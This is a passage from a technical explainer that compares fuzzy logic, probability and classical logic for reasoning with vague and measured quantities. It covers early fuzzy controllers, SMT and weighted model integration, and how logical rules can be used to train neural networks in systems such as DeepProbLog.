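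Defenders of fuzzy logic named expert systems that Elkan had missed, and his replies appear in Elkan and colleagues. The strongest example was Cadiag-2, a large medical diagnosis system, but it was described in the published papers only as undergoing clinical trials. Of the other systems that Dubois, Prade and Smets listed, one was described as under development, two were tools for building expert systems, and one was presented without any claim that it was in use. It is notable that experts in the field could not name a clear counterexample, but this does not prove that none existed, since companies often do not publish what they use.

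We cannot tell whether truth comes in degrees from the success of fuzzy controllers or the lack of fuzzy expert systems. Abe Mamdani, a pioneer of fuzzy control, pointed out that the success of fuzzy controllers does not show that fuzzy logic is philosophically correct, just as the success of logic circuits does not show that George Boole was right about the laws of thought. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk rejects Elkan's argument because the distinction it draws between controllers and expert systems is, in Serchuk's view, unfounded. Serchuk adds that this does not justify fuzzy logic, and that its supporters still have to explain why it is the right model of vagueness or uncertainty.

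It may also have mattered that Łukasiewicz logic with quantifiers has no complete system of axioms and rules, as the philosopher Jeff Pelletier noted in the same debate. Gödel logic with quantifiers does have one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Halpern proved a similar negative result for first-order logics of probability, so this problem gives neither side a clear advantage.

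Twenty years after the debate, Dubois and colleagues, who are among fuzzy logic's leading supporters, were still asking why so few AI papers use many-valued logics to represent gradual properties. They also asked how to choose among these logics and whether truth-functionality always makes sense in knowledge representation.

### Logics that keep both numbers

Some logicians combine degrees of truth with probabilities. Hájek and colleagues take an ordinary yes-or-no sentence, such as "Eva has a fever", and form a new one, "it is probable that Eva has a fever". The new sentence is vague because "probable" is a matter of degree, and they set its degree of truth equal to the probability of the original sentence. If the probability that Eva has a fever is 0.5, "it is probable that Eva has a fever" is true to degree 0.5, although "Eva has a fever" is still either true or false.

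This avoids the earlier problem with "and". The sentence "it is probable that A, and it is probable that B" gets its degree from the degrees of its two parts by a truth table. "It is probable that A and B" is a separate sentence, and the degrees of those two parts do not determine its degree. Fuzzy logic applies only to whole "it is probable that" sentences and their combinations, while classical logic applies to the statements inside them, such as "A and B".

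Hájek and colleagues use Łukasiewicz logic on the outside because its connectives add and subtract, which is what the laws of probability require. One of their axioms gives "it is probable that A or B" the same degree as this formula:

(probable(A) → probable(A and B)) → probable(B).

Suppose flu has probability 0.4, a cold has probability 0.3, and the two occur together with probability 0.1. In Łukasiewicz logic, the implication from "flu is probable" to "flu and a cold together are probable" has degree 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. The implication from that whole statement to "a cold is probable" has degree 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6. This equals the probability of having flu, a cold or both, which the usual addition rule gives as 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6.

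They prove that the assignments of degrees that satisfy their axioms are exactly the probability distributions. One can draw conclusions in the logic without a complete distribution. If "Ann has flu" is probable to degree at least 0.9, and "if Ann has flu, then Ann has a fever" to degree at least 0.8, it follows that her fever is probable to degree at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. Nilsson's probabilistic logic gave the same lower limit for these figures. In general, the highest degree provable for "it is probable that A" is the lowest probability of A in any distribution that fits the stored statements.

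*Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2026) extends this method to what agents know and what their actions bring about. In one example, an auction bidder considers how probable it is that a rival knows an item to be rare. The conditional "if 0.7, then it is probable that the rival knows" is completely true when the probability is at least 0.7. When the probability is 0.6, the conditional is true to degree 1 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.9, so it works as a vague statement that the probability is not much below 0.7. An extra connective turns it into the exact statement that the probability is at least 0.7, which is completely false when the probability is 0.6.

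Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár prove that deciding whether a formula of their logic can be completely true is PSPACE-complete, at least for models in which each state leads to finitely many others. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, though the time may grow much faster. They also identify several restricted versions of the logic for which the time needed to decide this grows only polynomially.

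The fuzzy layer may mainly simplify the syntax rather than add expressive power. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár cite a 2020 proof that the propositional versions of these logics can express exactly as much as an earlier probabilistic logic built on classical logic, and they report the argument that the fuzzy versions have a much simpler syntax. All of these logics require the sentence inside "probable" to be true or false. They allow "It is probable that Eva is above 38.0 °C", but not Zadeh's sentence about Mary, unless someone first sets a cutoff for "young".

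## How can rules made of symbols handle measurements?

The clinic's system has to turn a thermometer reading into a symbol before it can use the sentence "Eva is above 38.0 °C". The objection to discreteness is that this step loses too much information. A tiny change in a reading can abruptly change the conclusion if it crosses a threshold, and a symbol such as "high" leaves out the measured value and its error.

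Fuzzy logic mainly addresses the jump, and probability mainly addresses the error. Classical logic can do more about both than the complaint suggests.

### A fan with two rules

Suppose the clinic's waiting room has a fan and the staff write two rules for it:

- If the room is warm, run the fan at 40% of full speed.
- If the room is hot, run the fan at 100%.

If "hot" starts at exactly 27.5 °C, the fan jumps from 40% to 100% at that temperature. If the room's temperature hovers around that point, the fan will keep switching between the two speeds.

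A fuzzy controller lets both rules apply at once. Let "warm" have degree 1 at 25 °C and fall in a straight line to 0 at 30 °C, while "hot" rises from 0 to 1 over the same range. At 27 °C, the controller works in three steps:

1. Find the degree of each condition. The room is warm to degree 0.6 and hot to degree 0.4.
2. Give each rule's speed the degree of its condition as a weight. The speed of 40% gets weight 0.6, and 100% gets weight 0.4.
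3. Take the weighted average: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100 = 64%.

Engineers call the last step defuzzification, because it turns several partly applicable answers into one number for the machine.

| Room temperature | Warm | Hot | Fuzzy controller | Sharp boundary at 27.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.0 °C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 64% | 40% |
| 27.1 °C | 0.58 | 0.42 | 65.2% | 40% |
| 27.4 °C | 0.52 | 0.48 | 68.8% | 40% |
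| 27.6 °C | 0.48 | 0.52 | 71.2% | 100% |

A tenth of a degree now always changes the speed by 1.2 percentage points, so the jump has gone.

### The steam engine

The first fuzzy controller for a real machine ran a model steam engine at Queen Mary College in London. In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, Assilian explains that the project began with controllers meant to learn by watching a person run the engine, but they learned slowly and poorly. Assilian thought that human operators often knew a good strategy in words but had trouble turning it into consistent numerical settings. Fuzzy sets offered a way to give the computer the strategy in words.

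The computer controlled the boiler's pressure with a heater and the engine's speed with a throttle. Every ten seconds, it measured how far the pressure and speed were from their targets and how quickly those gaps were changing. It rounded each figure to one of 13 or 14 levels. It could then turn the heater up or down by as many as seven steps and the throttle by as many as two.

Under one rule, in effect, the heat should go up a lot if the pressure is far below its target and not already rising quickly. Suppose the pressure is four levels too low and steady. "Far below" then has degree 0.4, and "not already rising quickly" has degree 1. Assilian took the minimum of the degrees joined by "and", so the rule applies to degree 0.4. "Up a lot" has degrees 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 for increases of four, five, six and seven steps. The controller caps these at 0.4, which leaves five, six and seven steps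 tied for the highest degree. No other rule applies to more than degree 0.1, so the controller takes the middle of the tie and turns the heater up six steps.

Assilian began with 11 rules for the heater and 11 for the throttle. The pressure rose well but then wandered around its target. A record of which rules had determined each action showed that the main cause was a rule that left the heater unchanged whenever the pressure was close to its target and changing slowly, even if it was drifting away. Assilian revised three heater rules, added four and deleted two throttle rules. The engine then settled at its targets.

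For comparison, Assilian had also built a conventional controller from a mathematical model of the engine. The two controllers' best pressure curves were so similar that "a choice between the two is difficult". Mamdani and Assilian (1999), in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, a reprint of their 1975 article, describe the strategy written in words as "far better than expected". The evidence comes from one small engine, and the same person designed both controllers.

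This experiment doesn't show that smoothness caused the success. The inputs were already in coarse steps, and the controller chose the action with the highest degree instead of averaging. If the waiting-room fan worked that way, it would still jump from 40% to 100% at 27.5 °C, where the degree of "hot" overtakes that of "warm". In the version that ignored the engine's speed, a table with 14 × 13 = 182 entries could have replaced all the heater rules. The fuzzy rules provided a quick way to fill in such a table and correct it.

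### A trial at a steelworks

*Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning* (Mamdani and Gaines, 1976), the proceedings of a London workshop, includes a report on an early industrial trial by G. A. Carter and M. J. Hague of British Steel. The plant made sinter, a baked mixture of iron ore and other materials. Before baking, a drum mixed the materials with water. If the mixture was too dry or too wet, too little air passed through it and production slowed. The best amount of water changed with the ingredients, and between 10% and 30% of the measured signal was noise.

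Fifteen fuzzy rules adjusted the water according to the current error and the sum of past errors. One rule left the water unchanged if the error was about zero and the sum was small. Carter and Hague used the rules to generate a table of outputs. They measured how much the mixture's resistance to air varied under manual control and under each controller. The figures below are standard deviations of the sensor readings, in volts.

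| Date in 1975 | Controller | Manual control | With the controller | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Fuzzy | 0.27 | 0.16 | −40% |
| 23 September | Fuzzy | 0.26 | 0.20 | −23% |
| 23 September | Fuzzy, output scale halved | 0.26 | 0.16 | −38% |
| 23 September | Fuzzy, output scale doubled | 0.26 | 0.27 | +4% |
| 2 October | Conventional | 0.18 | 0.12 | −33% |

The fuzzy controller clearly improved on manual control, but its advantage over the conventional one is doubtful. The conventional controller usually achieved reductions of 20% to 40%, and the two ran on different days, when the plant varied by different amounts under manual control. Changing one scale factor also made the difference between a 38% improvement and none. At the workshop, Hague said the fuzzy controller cost more than the conventional one, even when implemented as a simple table.

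Another speaker at the workshop worried that no theory showed that fuzzy controllers were stable (that they would not drive a machine into growing oscillations). Mamdani replied that proofs of stability rely on mathematical models that are not always exact, and that tuning could cure oscillations. This is a reasonable defence for a sinter plant, but Mamdani agreed that fuzzy logic was unsuitable for some fast and accurate military systems.

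### Is it logic or interpolation?

Interpolation means estimating values between known points. The fan's two rules fix its speed at two points, 40% at 25 °C and 100% at 30 °C, and the controller draws a straight line between them:

speed = 40 + 12 × (temperature − 25).

An engineer could program this formula without mentioning "warm", "hot" or degrees of truth, and the fan would behave in the same way.

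With more measurements, the controller also needs an "and", so the choice of logic could matter more. UNIDO's *Kiln Control* (1980), a paper by an engineer at the Danish company F.L. Smidth, provides a useful test. It describes a simplified controller for a cement kiln, a huge rotating oven. The controller uses the amount of unreacted lime in the product, which is a sign of too little heat, and the trend in torque, the turning force the kiln needs. Three descriptions of each give nine rules. In the paper's example, the lime is high to degree 0.85 and normal to degree 0.07, while the torque is steady to degree 0.75 and falling to degree 0.08. Only four rules then apply:

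| Lime and torque | Degree (minimum) | Fuel change in the rule | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and steady | 0.75 | +150 litres an hour | +113 |
| High and falling | 0.08 | +300 | +24 |
| Normal and steady | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal and falling | 0.07 | +150 | +11 |

The controller adds the contributions and increases the fuel by 148 litres an hour. If we instead divide by the total of the degrees, as in the fan's weighted average, the minimum gives 152 litres, multiplication gives 153, and the Łukasiewicz "and" gives 150. These three functions give very different results for the sorites and for contradictions, but in this example they differ by about 2%. Without the division, the differences are large (147, 117 and 90 litres before rounding), though an engineer tuning the kiln could compensate by changing the fuel figures.

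Charles Elkan also argued that fuzzy operators were not essential. In a debate published with colleagues, he attributed the success of fuzzy controllers to the ease of improving them. Because they have few rules and no rule uses another's conclusion, an engineer can trace a fault to a particular rule and correct its numbers a little at a time. Other systems of rules with adjustable numbers should have the same advantages. Assilian had similarly noticed that replacing the minimum with multiplication and the maximum with addition would make the fuzzy controller's calculations identical to those of the learning controllers.

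Most of the smoothness therefore comes from interpolation. The words are still valuable because they let operators state what they know when nobody has a good model of the machine. The patent *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up* reports that early attempts to control kilns with mathematical models gave disappointing results and never became commercial products. UNIDO's paper acknowledges that the fuzzy controller was no better than an experienced operator, but says it could take over much of the dull work. *High level control in cement production*, an article in the trade magazine World Cement, reports that many cement companies later tried predictive models and then returned to fuzzy control because it was more robust.

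### How likely is a fever at 37.9?

The fan's controller treats every reading as exact. It gives 27 °C a membership of 0.4 in "hot" whether the thermometer is accurate to 0.01 °C or only to 1 °C. Assilian suggested replacing an unreliable reading with a fuzzy set of nearby values, but the steam engine controller did not use this method. Probability offers a more direct way to include the measurement error.

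Suppose the errors of the clinic's thermometer follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, so about two-thirds of its readings are within 0.2 °C of the true temperature. Suppose also that the staff start with a flat prior, treating all true temperatures as equally likely before the reading. After a reading of 37.9 °C, the possible true temperatures form a bell curve centred on 37.9 °C. The threshold of 38.0 °C is half a standard deviation above the centre, so the probability that the patient's temperature is above the threshold is about 0.31, the share of the curve beyond that point.

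| Reading | Standard deviation of the error | Probability of being above 38.0 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 37.9 °C | 0.2 °C | 0.31 |
| 38.1 °C | 0.2 °C | 0.69 |
| 40.1 °C | 0.2 °C | more than 0.9999 |
| 37.9 °C | 0.05 °C | 0.02 |

The system can also combine readings. If a nurse measures Ann twice and gets 37.9 and 38.4, the clinic's original knowledge base becomes inconsistent because it equates her temperature with both numbers. If the two errors are independent, the average of 38.15 has a standard deviation of only 0.14, and the probability that she is above 38.0 °C is 0.86.

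These results depend on the prior. If most people who come to the clinic have temperatures near 37.0 °C, a reading of 37.9 is more likely to be too high than too low. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 37.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability after one reading of 37.9 is 0.11 instead of 0.31.

Probability still leaves a sharp boundary, because the staff must either isolate a patient or not, but it gives them reasons for where to put it. Suppose that failing to isolate a patient with a fever is three times as bad as isolating one without. The staff should then isolate anyone whose probability of a fever is above 1/4. Under the flat prior, that means a reading above about 37.87 °C, or 37.97 °C with the more accurate thermometer.

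### Logic programs with bell curves

The ProbLog programs described earlier choose whether each basic fact is true or false. Programmers can extend them by letting the program draw numbers as well:

```
0.1::flu(X) ← patient(X).
temperature(X) ~ normal(38.5, 0.7) ← patient(X), flu(X).
temperature(X) ~ normal(37.0, 0.5) ← patient(X), not flu(X).
reading(X) ~ normal(temperature(X), 0.2) ← patient(X).
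fever(X) ← temperature(X) > 38.0.
```

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from", and the numbers in brackets are the mean and standard deviation. The figures are only illustrative. In the second line, a patient with flu has a temperature drawn from a bell curve centred on 38.5 °C. In the fourth, the reading is drawn from another curve, centred on the true temperature. Rules of this form are called distributional clauses. A possible world now includes an exact temperature and reading for every patient, along with the usual true and false facts.

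If the thermometer shows 37.9 °C, the probability of flu rises from 0.10 to 0.19. A reading of 38.1 raises it to 0.36, and one of 40.1 to more than 0.9999. Because the program keeps the number, the size of the reading affects every conclusion that depends on it.

Hybrid ProbLog, an earlier extension, also allows facts with continuous values, but its rules can compare such a value only with a constant, as in "above 38.0", not with another continuous value. The solver can therefore divide the scale into intervals and treat each one like an ordinary probabilistic fact. For a patient without flu in the program above, it needs only two intervals: up to 38.0 °C (probability 0.98) and above 38.0 °C (probability 0.02).

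This method fails for a question such as "Is Ann hotter than Ben?", because no fixed set of intervals separates the cases. Suppose Ann's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 38.0 to 38.4 °C, and Ben's anywhere from 37.8 to 38.2 °C. The possible pairs of temperatures form a square with sides of 0.4 and an area of 0.16. Ben is hotter only in a triangle at one corner, whose slanted edge is the line where the two temperatures are equal. The triangle's area is 0.02, so the probability that Ann is hotter is 1 − 0.02/0.16 = 0.875.

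Distributional clauses permit such comparisons, and solvers usually estimate the answers by sampling. They draw many possible worlds at random and count how often a statement is true. The probability of drawing any exact value, such as 37.9000…, is 0, so the solver weights each sampled world by how well its true temperature fits the observed reading.

Sampling works for complicated programs but gives only approximate answers. With 10,000 unweighted samples, an estimate of a probability of 0.31 is typically off by about 0.005. Reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples.

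Rules about continuous quantities can also apply to objects that nobody listed in advance. In Belle's example, a robot observes objects' positions, and the errors in its observations are normally distributed. The rule has a variable for the object's identity, and the system fills it in as the robot encounters objects while planning.

### Classical formulas over real numbers

A classical knowledge base can keep the temperature reading. It can store the formula for the fan's speed, just as it can store a membership function, and it then entails that the speed is 64% at 27 °C and 65.2% at 27.1 °C. Each of those statements is either true or false, yet the speed changes smoothly. The fan's behaviour jumped because of the rules the staff chose, which classical logic did not require.

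Classical sentences can also describe a limited error. In the first version of the clinic's knowledge base, the temperature was equal to the reading. Suppose the staff replace that rule with one that allows an error of up to 0.3 °C:

∀x (Reading(x) − 0.3 ≤ Temperature(x) ≤ Reading(x) + 0.3).

If Ann's reading is 38.1 °C, her temperature can be anything from 37.8 to 38.4 °C, so the knowledge base entails neither that she has a fever nor that she doesn't. If her reading is 40.1 °C, her temperature is at least 39.8 °C, so the knowledge base entails that she has a fever. Two readings together can narrow the range. A reading of 37.9 °C allows 37.6 to 38.2 °C, and one of 38.4 °C allows 38.1 to 38.7 °C, so together they put her temperature between 38.1 and 38.2 °C, which counts as a fever.

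Computers can draw such conclusions with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique that combines a solver for propositional logic with a solver for a subject such as arithmetic. To test whether a reading of 38.1 entails a fever, an SMT solver assumes that there is no fever and looks for a contradiction:

1. The propositional solver treats each inequality as a plain true-or-false atom. It finds a set of truth values that satisfies the sentences, here with "Temperature > 38.0" false.
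2. The arithmetic solver checks whether any real number fits those truth values. A temperature of 37.9 °C does, so Ann may have no fever and the conclusion does not follow.
3. If no number fits, as with a reading of 40.1, the propositional solver rules out that combination and tries another. When no combinations remain, the conclusion is proved.

According to Belle, engineers use SMT to verify systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour. For example, a solver could prove that the fan's speed never exceeds 100% between 25 and 30 °C, or that a change of 0.1 °C never alters the speed by more than 1.2 percentage points. Testing the fan at a few hundred temperatures could not prove either claim for every temperature in the range.

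Solvers work best on linear formulas, which add variables and multiply them only by constants. Formulas that multiply variables together are harder, but Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can determine whether any first-order sentence about real numbers is true if the sentence uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. No algorithm can do this for all such sentences about whole numbers.

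SMT therefore shows that logical formulas can describe more than separate categories. It also preserves the size of a measurement and any fixed limit on its error. But it does not distinguish likely errors from unlikely ones. Readings of 37.8 and 38.2 both leave it undecided whether the patient has a fever, even though the second makes a fever much more probable. The conclusion also still changes abruptly at 38.3, since only readings above 38.3 entail a fever. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, so the staff would have to choose a limit and accept that a few errors would exceed it.

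### Adding up weights over a continuous range

Weighted model integration combines SMT formulas with probabilities. It extends weighted model counting, described earlier, which adds up the weights of the worlds in which a formula is true. When worlds contain real numbers, there are too many to add one by one. Instead, the solver integrates the weights for each combination of true and false statements, which means finding the area or volume under a curve, and then adds the results.

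Suppose the thermometer shows 37.9 °C and works properly with probability 0.9. Let e be the true temperature minus the reading, so the patient's temperature is above 38.0 °C if e is greater than 0.1 °C.

- If the thermometer works, e lies between −0.4 and 0.4, with a triangular curve that peaks at 0. Its height is (0.4 − |e|) / 0.16.
- If it is faulty, e is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, so the height of the curve is always 0.5.

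There is one yes-or-no fact, so the solver has two integrals to calculate:

0.9 × ∫ from 0.1 to 0.4 of (0.4 − e) / 0.16 de = 0.9 × 0.28125 ≈ 0.253

0.1 × ∫ from 0.1 to 1 of 0.5 de = 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045

The probability of a fever is their sum, about 0.298. The triangular curve is a simple substitute for a bell curve. If the thermometer always worked, the triangular curve would give 0.28, close to the 0.31 found earlier. Many solvers use curves like this, made of polynomial pieces, because a computer can integrate polynomials exactly. The area under part of a normal curve has no simple formula.

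The computation needed for an exact answer grows quickly. With 20 thermometers that may each be faulty, there can be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of working and faulty thermometers, and each may need an integral over 20 errors at once. Solvers can avoid much of this work if the thermometers do not affect one another, but rules that compare patients make the integrals depend on one another. Even without real-valued variables, the task becomes weighted model counting, which is #P-hard. Belle describes the opposite special case, with no yes-or-no variables and a weight of 1 for every solution. The answer is then the volume of a shape with flat sides, which is also hard to compute exactly in many dimensions.

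Researchers are looking for ways to reduce this computation. Some solvers compile the formula into a circuit, as ProbLog does for discrete facts. Others compute an estimate, and *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) extends approximate counting to formulas with continuous variables.

*Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) uses probabilities to help solve SMT problems. If each variable's weights for true and false add up to 1, weighted model counting gives the probability that a formula is true when its variables are set at random according to those weights. The paper extends this measure to real variables and computes it with decision diagrams. A solver can then adjust the probabilities gradually to make the formula more likely to be true, even though the formula can only be true or false.

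*Foundations of MT-PDCL* (2026) tries to bring exact integration into logic programming. It argues that replacing variables with a finite list of individuals and values, as ProbLog's solver does, limits exact inference to discrete problems. In its language, a possible world consists of independent continuous variables and random causal events. Rules can refer directly to continuous quantities, and the system integrates over them. When several rules support one conclusion, the system combines them with a continuous version of "noisy-or". For two rules, this is MYCIN's formula x + y − xy, with the same assumption of independence.

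## Which graded logic works better for training neural networks?

The clinic's programs have so far reasoned from facts and measurements that the staff supplied. Suppose the staff now want a neural network to estimate from a recording of a patient's cough whether the patient has flu and whether they have a cold. The network has one output between 0 and 1 for each illness and many adjustable numbers, called weights. The staff have thousands of recordings but few diagnoses. However, they know that every recorded patient had flu, a cold or both, and they want to use that rule in training.

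Networks usually learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how bad the outputs are. The training program computes the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

A rule that can only be true or false doesn't show gradient descent which way to adjust the network. Suppose the network outputs 0.3 for flu and 0.4 for a cold, and an output of at least 0.5 counts as true. "Flu or a cold" is then false. It stays false if the output for a cold rises to 0.49, and becomes true at 0.5. The slope is zero everywhere except at that jump, where it is undefined.

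Gradient descent added a practical reason to complain about classical logic's rigidity and discreteness. Even Belle, who defends logic against most of its critics, accepts that classical first-order logic is not well suited to differentiation. Network outputs can easily be kept between 0 and 1, so many researchers treated them as degrees of truth, while others treated them as probabilities.

### Three slopes for one rule

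The table shows three ways to score "flu or a cold" when the outputs are 0.3 and 0.4. Each slope is how fast the score rises as that output rises.

| Version of "or" | Score | Slope for flu | Slope for a cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz: x + y, up to 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability: x + y − xy | 0.58 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The maximum passes the whole signal to the output for a cold. If nothing else intervenes, training raises that output to 1 and leaves flu at 0.3, so a small initial difference determines which output rises. The Łukasiewicz version raises both outputs equally until flu reaches 0.45 and cold reaches 0.55. Their sum is then 1, so the rule counts as completely true and the signal stops, although neither output is much higher than the other.

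The probabilistic version assumes that the two illnesses are independent. With outputs of 0.45 and 0.55, it gives a score of only 0.75 and slopes of 0.45 and 0.55, so training continues. The slope for each illness is 1 minus the output for the other, so the lower one output is, the more strongly training raises the other. Product fuzzy logic uses the same formula for "or", so both approaches give the same score and slopes for this rule.

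van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, worked through the slopes of many fuzzy connectives in this way. Some of the worst problems arise with "for all". Suppose a rule is true to degree 0.98 for each of 100 patients. Łukasiewicz logic adds the degrees and subtracts 99, which gives less than 0, so "the rule holds for all patients" has degree 0 and a slope of 0. If the degrees are random, the slope is nonzero in only one case in n! for n patients, which for ten patients is one in 3,628,800. The accumulation of small losses that made this logic good at the sorites makes it nearly useless for training on many examples.

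The minimum has a slope only for the patient who fits the rule worst. If that patient is a genuine exception, as Ben may be with his flu and no fever, training would concentrate on "correcting" a correct output. Multiplication works better if the program takes the logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum. Each patient then contributes a slope of 1/x, where x is the degree to which the rule holds for that patient. A patient at 0.1 has ten times the influence of one at 1, but every patient has some influence. This approach matches cross-entropy, a standard loss function for classification networks.

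### Which half of a rule should change?

The rule "if flu, then fever" raises a further difficulty, because a violation can be repaired by either raising fever or lowering flu. Suppose another network outputs 0.9 for flu and 0.2 for fever. If we read the rule as "not flu, or fever" and use the probabilistic "or", its score is 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The slope is 0.9 for raising fever and 0.8 for lowering flu, so training does some of both, even though the rule doesn't show which output was wrong.

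Product logic's own "if-then", the residuum, behaves much worse because it divides fever by flu whenever flu is larger. If flu is 0.1 and fever is 0, the slope for raising fever is 10, even though the network's value for flu is low. Training with the Gödel residuum never lowers the truth value of the first half of a rule. Both residuums have a slope of 0 whenever the second half is at least as true as the first.

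van Krieken and colleagues tested these predictions on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They gave the network labels for only 1% of the images. For the rest, they added rules such as "if x is a zero and y is a zero, then x and y are the same digit". The network had to learn both the digits and the relation "same". Without the rules it classified 95.2% of the test images correctly. The table gives the percentage with the rules, under two readings of "if A, then B".

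| Logic | "Not A, or B" | Residuum |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Product | 96.5 | 94.8 |

Accuracy without rules varied by about 0.2 percentage points, so only the 96.5% result is a clear gain. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the rules had ten times as much weight in the product runs as in the others.

Under product logic, 92% of the training signal went to lowering the truth value of the first halves of rules. This was nearly always the right direction, but it is weak evidence of good reasoning, because two random images are rarely both zeros, so lowering "x is a zero and y is a zero" is usually right by chance. The signal for raising the second halves was right 72% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

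The best result, 98.0%, came from more rules and a mixture of operators from different logics, including a modified "if-then" that the researchers designed for the purpose. Such mixtures no longer obey the usual logical laws, and they are sensitive to changes in their operators. In a similar mixture, on a task about pairs of digits that add up to 9, replacing the "and" and "or" with those of product logic cut the accuracy from 97.0% to 20.3%, although product logic had been the best choice when used for every operator. Van Krieken and colleagues also cite an existing method that made better use of unlabelled images without rules, reaching 98.9% with only 100 labels.

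### When the wording of a rule matters

Product fuzzy logic and probability give different values when a sentence mentions the same thing twice. If flu has the value 0.3, product logic gives "flu or flu" a degree of 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51, but its probability is still 0.3. The slope with respect to flu's value is 1.4 under product logic and 1 under probability.

Ordinary rules also repeat propositions, as the artificial example "flu or flu" does. Suppose flu, a cough and a sore throat each have the value 0.5, and the staff want to say that a patient has flu and at least one of the two symptoms.

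| Wording | Product logic | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (flu and cough) or (flu and sore throat) | 0.4375 | 0.375 |
| flu and (cough or sore throat) | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The two wordings are equivalent in classical logic, so they are true in the same possible worlds and have the same probability. But product logic counts flu twice in the first, so simplifying the wording would change what the network learns. Elkan's warning about simplifying fuzzy rules therefore applies to training too. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that product logic matches the probability computed from independent outputs if no basic statement occurs more than once. When a statement is repeated, product logic may still give a reasonable approximation, but they leave open how good.

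Probability also suits the meaning of the outputs better, because whether a patient has flu is uncertain rather than vague. Van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge that their classification task is probabilistic and that applying fuzzy operators to such tasks is common. Fuzzy operators are attractive mainly because they are fast.

### Three systems and one definition

Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, use fuzzy logic. They represent each patient or object as a list of numbers. For a predicate such as Flu(x), a network turns the list into a degree of truth, and fuzzy operators combine these degrees into a truth value for each rule. Training adjusts the networks to make the whole knowledge base as true as possible.

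Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues published in 2018, uses probabilistic logic. It treats the network's outputs as probabilities of independent facts and uses weighted model counting to find the probability that the rules hold. Suppose the rule is "flu or a cold" and the outputs are 0.3 for flu and 0.4 for a cold. The rule holds if the patient has both illnesses (probability 0.12), only flu (0.18) or only a cold (0.28). Weighted model counting adds these to get 0.58. The loss is the negative logarithm of that total, about 0.54, and would be 0 if the rule were certain to hold.

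*Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) gives such systems a single definition. For every possible world, a logical value is multiplied by a weight that expresses belief in that world, and the products are summed (or integrated, if the worlds vary continuously). The paper classifies 26 systems by how each fits this definition. In semantic loss, the logical value is 1 if the rules hold in the world and 0 if they do not, and the weight is the world's probability. In a typical fuzzy system, the networks select one assignment of degrees, which receives all the weight, and the logical value is the rules' degree of truth under that assignment.

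Training by gradient descent doesn't require sentences to be partly true, because in the probabilistic systems the gradients come from the weights of the worlds, which can change smoothly.

### Learning digits from their sums

DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built on ProbLog, puts the network inside a probabilistic logic program. Their best-known test used pairs of MNIST images. In slightly simplified form, the program is:

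```
nn(digit_net, X, [0,…,9]) :: digit(X,0); … ; digit(X,9).
addition(X,Y,Z) ← digit(X,X2), digit(Y,Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.
```

The first line takes the probabilities of the ten digits from a network, and the second defines addition. The training data gave only the sum of the digits in each pair of images, with no labels for single images.

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being an 8, and gives the second 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 0. The known sum is 8, which can come from 3 + 5, with probability 0.48, or 8 + 0, with probability 0.08. The total is 0.56, and training adjusts the network to raise it. The slope of this total with respect to the probability that the first image is a 3 is 0.8, the probability that the second is a 5. The slope for the first image being an 8 is only 0.2. The ten probabilities for an image add up to 1, so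 raising the probability of a 3 lowers that of an 8. ProbLog's circuit computes these slopes along with the total probability and passes them to the network, which continues with ordinary gradient descent.

For comparison, Manhaeve and colleagues trained a conventional network to look at both images and choose one of the 19 possible sums. The longer account, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), reports that DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate, though with 30,000 training examples the difference was "significant, but not immense". The conventional network had to learn about 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network had to learn only the ten digits because the program did the adding. That network, once trained, also works for longer numbers without further training.

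### Where the rules go

Early comparisons usually tested whole systems against each other, so it was hard to tell which difference mattered. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, present software that lets a researcher change the logic and keep everything else the same. They also varied whether the rules were inside the system or in the loss. Rules inside the system compute the answer from the network's outputs, as in DeepProbLog. Rules in the loss, as in semantic loss, only penalise inconsistent outputs during training, so the network must still produce the answer itself.

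The table shows how often each version added two numbers correctly, as a median percentage over ten runs.

| Logic and place of the rules | One-digit numbers | Two digits | Three digits | Four digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, inside | 97.9 | 95.6 | 94.2 | 91.8 |
| Product, inside | 97.9 | 96.1 | 94.1 | 91.7 |
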